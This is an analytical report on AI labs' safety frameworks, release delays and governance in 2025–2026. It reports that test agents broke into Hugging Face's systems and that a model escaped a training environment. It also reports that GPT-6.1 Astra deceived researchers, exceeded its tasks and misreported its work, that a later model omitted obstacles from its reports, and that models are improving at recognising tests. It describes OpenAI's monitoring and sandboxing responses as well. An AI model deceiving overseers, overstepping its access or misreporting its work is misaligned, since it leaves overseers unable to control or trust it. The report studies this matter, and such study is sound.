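OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. It sets two capability thresholds for each danger. A model at "High" makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and a model at "Critical" creates a new kind.

The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own safeguards for that danger, provided it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

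The last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has almost no safeguards, since a filter that catches one dangerous request in ten is better than none. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but it gets easier to meet as competitors get more careless. Suppose a careless lab's model helps 1,000 criminals with cyberattacks, and looser safeguards at OpenAI would let its model help 50. If all 50 could have used the other model anyway, OpenAI would add almost nothing to the danger. If every lab reasoned this way, they could all lower their safeguards to nearly the level of the most careless one.

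Outsiders can at least object to a change that OpenAI has to announce. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides if a model's safeguards are good enough, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this happens. A competitor's carelessness could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without anyone outside OpenAI knowing. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its posts about preparing GPT-6 Astra for release in August and September 2026.

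The same revision shows that OpenAI's release schedule shaped its safety framework. The company said it could now release better models "more often than ever" and needed automated tests to match that pace. Every covered model goes through those tests. Slower work, such as trials with human experts or laboratory studies, happens when the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. OpenAI attributed the faster pace to its newer reasoning models, which needed less training to gain new abilities, and did not mention investors or rivals as a cause.

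### Persuasion leaves the list

The 2023 version of the framework included persuasion among the dangers OpenAI would test for. A model would reach the Critical threshold if its persuasive power was "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests, according to the text thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Version 2 dropped persuasion, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the next day in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

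OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, and OpenAI must be able to measure the AI capability involved. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be something that couldn't happen without frontier AI, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but didn't say which ones it fails. It may fail on severity, since a manipulated election, for example, might kill nobody and do damage that is hard to measure in dollars.

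OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, by banning the use of its products for political campaigning, investigating influence operations, and setting rules in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. It argued that many of the problems need a society-wide response. thezvi accepted that, but didn't think it excused OpenAI from testing for the danger.

Under the framework, a model's score on a persuasion test can no longer block its release. The Model Spec is a weaker check, because it sets out how models should behave but OpenAI can release one that falls short. When OpenAI updated the Model Spec in October 2026, it said its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

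Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation, a subject OpenAI had chosen to drop, according to METR's December 2025 comparison. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and included harmful manipulation among the risks it covers. These requirements seem to have led OpenAI to address the subject again in some form, though its *Preparedness Framework* still doesn't track it.

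### What the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its High rating for cyberattacks required. The dispute is about one table in OpenAI's safety framework.

The table lists each threshold's dangers and the safeguards it requires. For High cyber capability, the required safeguards include protection against misalignment, which here means a model causing harm without a user asking for it. This requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", so strictly it concerns OpenAI's own use of the model more than the public release. The dangers column mentions long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy might escape the controls that OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk.

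OpenAI defended its reading, that only models with long-range autonomy need these safeguards, by calling the wording ambiguous. The safeguards column contains no such exception, though the reading makes some sense because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to cause this kind of harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, interpreted the cyber threshold as triggering safeguards against misalignment long before this dispute gave anyone a reason to prefer one reading.

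According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. If the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI can't measure, it may never have to apply them. Under the framework, OpenAI should assume the worst plausible score when a model hides its abilities during tests, which is a similar problem. The same caution about long-range autonomy would have meant applying the safeguards.

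Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which made the accusation. She reports that thezvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also found the wording clear. She also notes that OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards for the High level, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Outsiders could raise the question only because OpenAI disclosed this. The critics have the better reading of the text, but no independent body had the authority to decide the matter before the release.

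Gallagher describes a similar dispute at Google. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that Google had run further ones and found the update safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. She infers this from the timing and may be right. Either way, Google didn't publish new evaluation results with the update, despite the very large improvement.

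### Softer promises to pause at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Even the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, gave it an alternative to pausing. Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if a model got close to a threshold before the protections were ready, or take other steps to keep the model from getting there unprotected.

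The February 2025 version was weaker in two ways. A hold on deployment or development became only a possible part of Google's response, and Google wrote that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones. It argued that some protections do society little good if only one lab has them. That is a fair point about theft, since a thief can steal a dangerous model from whichever lab guards it worst. But Google's condition is broader than OpenAI's competitor clause, which requires OpenAI to confirm that a particular competitor has been careless and to announce that it is responding. Google did not specify which protections it would apply regardless of what other labs did.

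In December 2025, METR still counted Google among the companies whose frameworks include conditions for halting development. That kind of count is based on whether a framework contains such a condition, so it doesn't reflect a change in wording from "would" to "might".

In its framework, as METR quoted it in the same comparison, Meta committed more bluntly to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Meta still had a lot of discretion, because it decided whether the risk could be reduced. It also based its thresholds on whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If Meta took "frontier AI" to mean only its own model, a competitor's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold, much as a competitor clause would. OpenAI avoids this problem for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available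 in 2021.

The evidence that Meta later retreated is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 finding on pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports this finding but does not give the wording that Meta changed. The claim about Meta therefore depends on the reviewers' judgement, whereas the change at Google DeepMind is visible in the framework's text.

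### xAI's threshold

xAI's first draft framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came out that August, six months after xAI's own deadline, according to Gallagher. It included the kind of threshold critics often ask for, one that leaves less to a lab's judgement. It barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when pressured to.

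A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it carries out tasks than when it chats. xAI made the exception only when a model failed the test, which is hard to distinguish from ignoring the rule.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it would only be "just below the threshold", as she also says, if it were the rate of lying. Assuming it was, the model complied by a single percentage point. A score that close invites the suspicion that xAI trained the model to pass, which would be a good result if the model really had become more honest and a poor one if it had only learned to do well on MASK.

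The rest of xAI's framework was less firm. According to METR, xAI described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". METR also found conditions for halting a deployment but none for halting development. Still, the precise number made the exception easy to spot, while critics of OpenAI had to argue over the meaning of a table.

### OpenAI's framework after Astra

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, if a model reached Critical, the level for the most dangerous models, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

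On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It stopped only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the finding and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later without having published a new version of the framework.

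Whether this broke the rule depends on when the duty to halt began. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level, the framework requires extra safety and security controls during development, but it doesn't explicitly require a halt before a formal finding. OpenAI could say that it had specified the safeguards by the time it made the finding. On that reading it complied, but the rule gives a lab a reason to delay the finding while it keeps developing the model. OpenAI also hadn't set out a Critical standard in the framework beforehand, so outsiders could compare Astra's safeguards only with the general requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

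OpenAI did tighten its actual practice. In July, agents running one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described what it had changed:

- Code written by a model now has to run in a more isolated environment, with more barriers between it and the internet.
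- Automated monitors check all reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so. Previously OpenAI had monitored only some of them.
- If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work.

Monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI accepted that expense, and what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", while it was making large losses. This is evidence that a lab short of money will not always choose the cheaper course, although the break-in had left OpenAI with little choice.

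OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they would have broken in. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied. An incident in September provided better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration mistake, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

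OpenAI's framework itself has changed less. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it, while OpenAI said it would "evolve" the document. In mid-November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its protections at each stage from research to public release, but it hadn't announced a version 3 of the framework. Judging by its announcements, version 2 from April 2025 is still in force. OpenAI has therefore been running its internal research under stricter rules than those in its published framework, and it could relax those stricter rules without amending the framework.

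It is also unclear who applies the framework. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on published policies, research and press reports, and on a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral.

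The reviewers said the weaker pause commitments were "moving the goalposts" and had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios points out that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. These views matter more for the grades, which rely heavily on judgement, than for the finding on pauses, which anyone can check against the old and new frameworks. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. The three failing companies were among the four that hadn't answered the survey, so some of their low marks may be due to missing answers.

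*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed only the frameworks, scoring twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Much of what the criteria required was therefore missing from all twelve frameworks. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

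Both assessments mostly grade what a company has written down or disclosed. A lab can score well for a strict rule and then reinterpret it when a model is ready, as critics accuse OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Labs with investors and labs with parents

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that labs would discard frameworks like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher's summary, they argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training wouldn't tolerate safety commitments that cut into their returns. The prediction has held up well, but rivalry between labs would have led to the same result. Comparing labs with different funding sources is one way to tell the two explanations apart.

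| Lab | Main source of money at the time | What gave way | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Promise to pause softened and linked to other labs' conduct, February 2025 | The framework's text |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | Competitor clause added and persuasion dropped, April 2025 | The framework's text |
| xAI | Outside investors | Exception to its honesty threshold, August 2025 | The Midas Project's account |
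| Anthropic | Outside investors | General duty to pause removed, February 2026 | The framework's text |
| Meta | Its own advertising business | Commitment to pause weakened by July 2026 | The Institute's reviewers |

Google DeepMind is the most informative case because investor terms can't explain why it softened its framework. No outside investor had set conditions on its funding, and Alphabet announced its plan to raise $80 billion for AI only later. Google DeepMind also wasn't copying OpenAI or Anthropic, because it acted two months before OpenAI softened its framework and a year before Anthropic dropped its duty to pause. Investor terms therefore can't be the only reason labs weaken their frameworks. Meta's case supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is thinner.

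The comparison tests only the effect of depending on outside money and the conditions attached to it. Shareholders in general could still have influenced the changes. Alphabet and Meta are both listed companies, and their share prices depend partly on how well investors think they are doing in AI. A manager at Google DeepMind who worried about Alphabet's share price would have had much the same incentive as one at OpenAI who worried about the next funding round. Testing the effect of shareholders themselves would require a frontier lab without any, and all five of these labs have them.

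Investors could also have influenced Google indirectly, and the comparison does not rule this out. If their money let OpenAI and Anthropic release models faster, Google would have faced more competition. That competition would then be the immediate cause of Google's change, and investors would be part of the reason it was so intense.

The comparison also doesn't measure how much pressure each lab was under. Investor terms could have added to existing pressure at OpenAI or Anthropic, while Google and Meta weakened their frameworks for other reasons. On the whole, though, the labs with outside investors don't have the weaker frameworks, as might be expected if that were the case. In July 2025 SaferAI, the organisation behind the 65-criteria study, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. But these scores measure how good a framework was at one moment, not how much it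 had changed, and Anthropic had the most to give up because it started with the most demanding promises.

xAI scored 18% in the same ratings. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, which both depended on outside investors, was wider than the gap between either of them and the two labs with parents. In the Institute's later index, too, Anthropic came first and xAI failed. With so few labs this is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the people running a lab, and what they set out to do, affect its framework more than where its money comes from.

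## Releases and a listing held back on safety grounds

Labs have sometimes held a model back even though it cost them sales. Most of the known cases come from 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. By then both companies had far more money than in earlier years, which may have made it easier to wait.

### The first delays

In 2022 Anthropic finished training the first Claude but didn't release it. The company said it wanted more time for safety tests and didn't want to set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won most of the public's attention, while Claude went on sale in March 2023. Anthropic had raised about $700 million by then, so a lab could delay a release without the wealth labs have today, though Anthropic also had almost no customers to lose.

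OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on the same day as Claude. It spent much of that time testing the model and training it to refuse dangerous requests. Meanwhile, ChatGPT was attracting users with an older model, so the delay hurt OpenAI less than it might have.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected organisations because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Those organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and in June it published a joint system card for two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By September businesses were spending heavily on Fable. The restriction probably cost Anthropic some revenue, but the company was short of computing power and might have struggled to serve many more customers anyway.

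### OpenAI slows down Astra

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and said it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. This is the clearest case of a safety framework delaying a valuable model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that it might be the first time a leading lab had publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber risks, but OpenAI still intended to release it.

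OpenAI was also responding to the July break-in at Hugging Face. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools on its research computers, then checked individual projects before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

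OpenAI paused much of its model development, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, published by CNA. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI moved its safety research to the more secure systems first.

It is hard to say how much of this the framework would have achieved without the break-in. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's test results when it explained the slowdown. The same security work addressed both.

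OpenAI kept promoting Astra during the slowdown, and Altman showed it to important business customers in early August. On 26 August, executives were still refusing to estimate a launch date and said it depended on a new internal safety review, according to a TIME report that 董 summarised in *OpenAI押注Astra*. OpenAI released the model eight days later. The review may have finished quickly, or the launch may have been closer than the executives indicated.

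OpenAI sold a less useful version of Astra than the one it had built. It reserved the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers and acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### The September pause and the shelved model

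On 20 September a research model got out of a restricted training environment. In its incident report, OpenAI linked the escape to its decision to pause training of its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Earlier in September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the July break-in, so political pressure may also have contributed to the pause.

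The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. During the pause, OpenAI cut training off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

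Despite the pause, OpenAI released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the incident, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was to follow in October and to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the release.

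OpenAI described the problem more mildly. It said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Both are safety problems, but a model that changes files without permission and misreports what it did is also a bad product for business customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back too.

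Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's listing. OpenAI had planned to release the earlier model in October, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra.

The wait may not have solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Thezvi argued that similar scores from a more capable model mean OpenAI is losing ground, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests. Neither comparison includes GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved, so GPT-6.2 Astra could still be much better behaved than that model. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had sold that met its framework's High threshold for AI self-improvement,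 so capability kept rising during the months when OpenAI held back.

The day after that launch, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements "slow the pace of model releases". These requirements include safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use.

### What the delays cost OpenAI

OpenAI described significant costs from the August work but did not estimate the cost of the lost time. Its sales figures allow a rough estimate. Its revenue run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), and ended the quarter at about $50 billion. The run rate therefore grew by about $7 billion a month. If a delay removed one month of that growth and sales then caught up, OpenAI would have lost about $0.3 billion in revenue.

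GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more. The company's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That implies an outlook of about $62 billion. If the gap opened evenly over October and November, OpenAI missed about $1 billion of revenue in those two months.

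The Journal's sources blamed the stall largely on the weak debut of GPT-6.2. But that model didn't go on sale until mid-November, so it can't explain why sales were already flat in October. The absence of GPT-6.1 and competition from Claude Opus 5.5 are both plausible reasons. The $1 billion is best read as an upper limit on what the shelving cost by the end of November.

| Decision | Dates in 2026 | Trigger | What continued | Rough cost |
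|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down Astra | 7 August to 3 September | A possible framework threshold | Work that met stricter security rules | $0.3 billion if it cost a month of growth |
| Pause reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | The July break-in and Astra's test results | Smaller training runs and sales | Overlaps with the delay to Astra |
| Pause training of the most capable models | Late September to 1 October | An escape from a training environment | Sales and launches of other models | Not public |
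| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Due in October; replacement on 17 November | Poor behaviour in internal tests | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | At most about $1 billion by the end of November |

OpenAI could absorb these sums. It said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, but did not say how much of that was cash. It was on course to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). At that rate, it would burn $1 billion in about eight days.

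The effect on OpenAI's valuation could have been much larger. The company cut its target by $150 billion that autumn. But the investors quoted in press reports complained about its losses and how it compared with Anthropic, and none said they valued the company less because it was being careful. A slowdown in sales might have worried them whatever the cause.

### Smaller pauses at Anthropic and Meta

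In a post on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused some reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks. It had recently discovered the break-ins by its own models. The pause covered only the higher-risk environments, so other training could continue. Outsiders can't estimate how much the pause hurt the company without knowing which models used those environments.

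Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and the example supported his case that companies can be trusted to make such decisions themselves. Meta's advertising income made the delay easy to afford. Neither Meta nor Google DeepMind depends on outside investors for its AI work, yet Meta held back a model while Google DeepMind weakened its safety framework.

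### OpenAI's postponed listing

Altman told Fortune on 11 September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, saying, "Given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI and people close to it had been giving other reasons for waiting since June.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Timing of the listing | Reason |
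|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | OpenAI | Undecided, possibly "a while" | Some plans are easier for a private company |
| Late June | Press reports | Probably 2027 | SpaceX's falling shares and Altman's hope for a $1 trillion valuation |
| August | Sarah Friar, finance chief | 2027, or sooner if growth continued | No urgent need for money |
| 11 September | Altman | Not 2026 | Work on safety and alignment |
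| 4 November | Greg Brockman, president | Ready in 2027 | None reported |
| 1 December | Financial Times report | First half of 2027 | Weaker markets as background |

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, pointed out that the listing date had been 2027 for months while the explanation changed from valuation to readiness to safety. She added that this doesn't make the safety explanation untrue. In June SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then tumbled, which gave any company enough reason to hesitate. Nobody was presenting the delay as a sacrifice when Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, described the valuation Altman wanted.

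Altman did make a small concession when he ruled out a 2026 listing, which Friar had left open if the business kept accelerating. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, called his remark the first on-the-record confirmation. By November, Brockman was still saying only that the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

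He argued that OpenAI should wait because it needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Within three weeks of the interview, OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and shelved a flagship model, which gave his argument some support. If it had been marketing shares at the time, it would have had to explain both decisions to prospective buyers, and might have been tempted to delay them. But Anthropic disclosed a training delay in its prospectus and still listed successfully, so a listing doesn't rule out restraint.

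OpenAI might also have postponed its listing to gain another year before publishing figures that compared poorly with Anthropic's. Its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, while revenue grew only from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, according to Financial Express (2026). Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter. It was also overtaking OpenAI on revenue, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

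The delay also didn't cost OpenAI the money that Amazon had tied partly to a listing, because Amazon had finished paying in July. Friar told staff in August that the $122 billion round "gives us flexibility". Altman said OpenAI didn't feel pressure to list, and it had little reason to feel any after raising that much money so recently.

By December, OpenAI's decision to wait looked more costly. The company was struggling to complete its $20 billion round, and an investor in both companies called it the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing, according to finanzen.at's *OpenAI-IPO auf wackligem Fundament?* (2026). Two investors thought OpenAI might eventually have to list below $1.25 trillion, though $1.25 trillion would still be well above the $852 billion of March and the $1 trillion Altman reportedly wanted in June. An autumn listing might have raised more, or it might have failed for the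 same reasons the private round was struggling.

### Anthropic's call for a slower pace

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, the day Fortune released Altman's interview. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, had resigned from Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Amodei wrote that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He set out plans for coordination between companies and between countries, and committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company.

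Altman agreed publicly that "we need to pace the frontier" and told Fortune that leading labs might be close to a pact. Elon Musk also called for a more deliberate approach. It was unusual for three competitors to agree, but involving the evaluators was the only step Anthropic took without waiting for others. Evaluators can report that a lab is moving too fast, but a report doesn't itself slow the lab down.

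Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and on 19 November it listed its shares. Neither directly contradicts the essay, because Amodei had asked for an industry-wide slowdown and hadn't promised to stop releasing models. But Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, had observed that OpenAI's postponement left the next move to Amodei, and he went ahead with the listing.

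On the day of the listing, he explained his idea of pacing by comparing it to driving. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), he said AI now lets a company that used to drive at 60 miles an hour go at 200, and Anthropic might choose 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models properly. That would still be 50% faster than before. The same article cites METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which would be closer to 120 miles an hour. The comparison is loose, but the chief executive wants development to speed up less, which is different from a critic wanting it to slow down.

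Amodei also said Anthropic wouldn't bend to "business or political pressure" and that its stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He said others would copy a careful company if it could also be very successful.

Bond (2026) reported in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* that activists and safety researchers gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters that day to ask it to slow down. She also reported that Amodei and his six co-founders had each made about $280 million from selling shares and kept stakes worth about $23 billion. They had therefore sold only about 1% of their holdings and had far more to lose if a delay hurt the share price. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO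 change that?* (2026), other critics said the company's commitment to safety would now be tested.

After the listing, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the training of its next model, and the delay was still in effect in early December. This is the best evidence so far for Amodei's side. The essay didn't promise unilateral steps of this kind, but OpenAI had already taken several, and the share sale had just given Anthropic plenty of money to pay for the delay.

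### Whether ample funding made restraint affordable

Friar and Amodei both said that money gave their companies more freedom, and the figures support this. The most expensive OpenAI delay had cost at most about $1 billion by the end of November, less than 1% of what the company said it had on its balance sheet. The same loss would have been 5% of the savings of the hypothetical lab considered earlier, which had $20 billion.

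But funding doesn't explain why the labs held back when they did. In April 2025, when testers complained of having only days to examine OpenAI's models, the company had just agreed to a $40 billion investment. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, when it was losing more than $12 billion a quarter, was asking investors for another $30 billion, and would have found a new flagship most useful. Break-ins and bad test results came shortly before most of the year's pauses. Without them, OpenAI would probably have spent the same money on moving faster.

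These delays were also short. The pauses in training lasted days or weeks, and Astra's customers waited less than two months for a replacement. A lab with OpenAI's savings can afford delays like these several times a year. No lab has held back its best model long enough to lose a large share of its customers, so these cases don't show how much money would help a lab hold back a model if a safety problem took a year to fix.

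OpenAI may have less room to delay a release next time. It has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, and has told investors that revenue will triple to $105 billion that year. If its next flagship model fails a safety test in the spring, OpenAI will have to decide whether to delay the release while it prepares to go public.

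## Who can overrule investors on a release

Investors have little formal say over releases at OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's managers would first decide whether to release a model, but a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company could overrule them. At Anthropic, the board could overrule the managers, and an outside trust chooses most of the directors.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

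Anthropic's prospectus separates the right to vote from the right to profit. The terms below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
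| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Strategic investors such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The founders' Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic sells, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If Class A holders had 10 billion votes, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion, rising to about 12.05 billion if Anthropic issued another 2 billion Class A shares. The founders need this arrangement because they own so little of the company. Dario Amodei has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

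Each co-founder gets one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. Outside investors would therefore have the deciding say if one founder left and the other six split evenly. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, the arrangement begins to wind down, and Anthropic takes back the share after another 450 days.

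Managers and the board decide whether to release a model, while shareholders elect directors and vote on proposals. The founders' power over a release comes mostly from their jobs, since Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board. The Class F share protects the founders from investors who want to replace them.

The trust is the main outside check on the founders. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and its appointees have been a majority of the board since April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, as Ewan Kingston, who follows the trust's development, has noted. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

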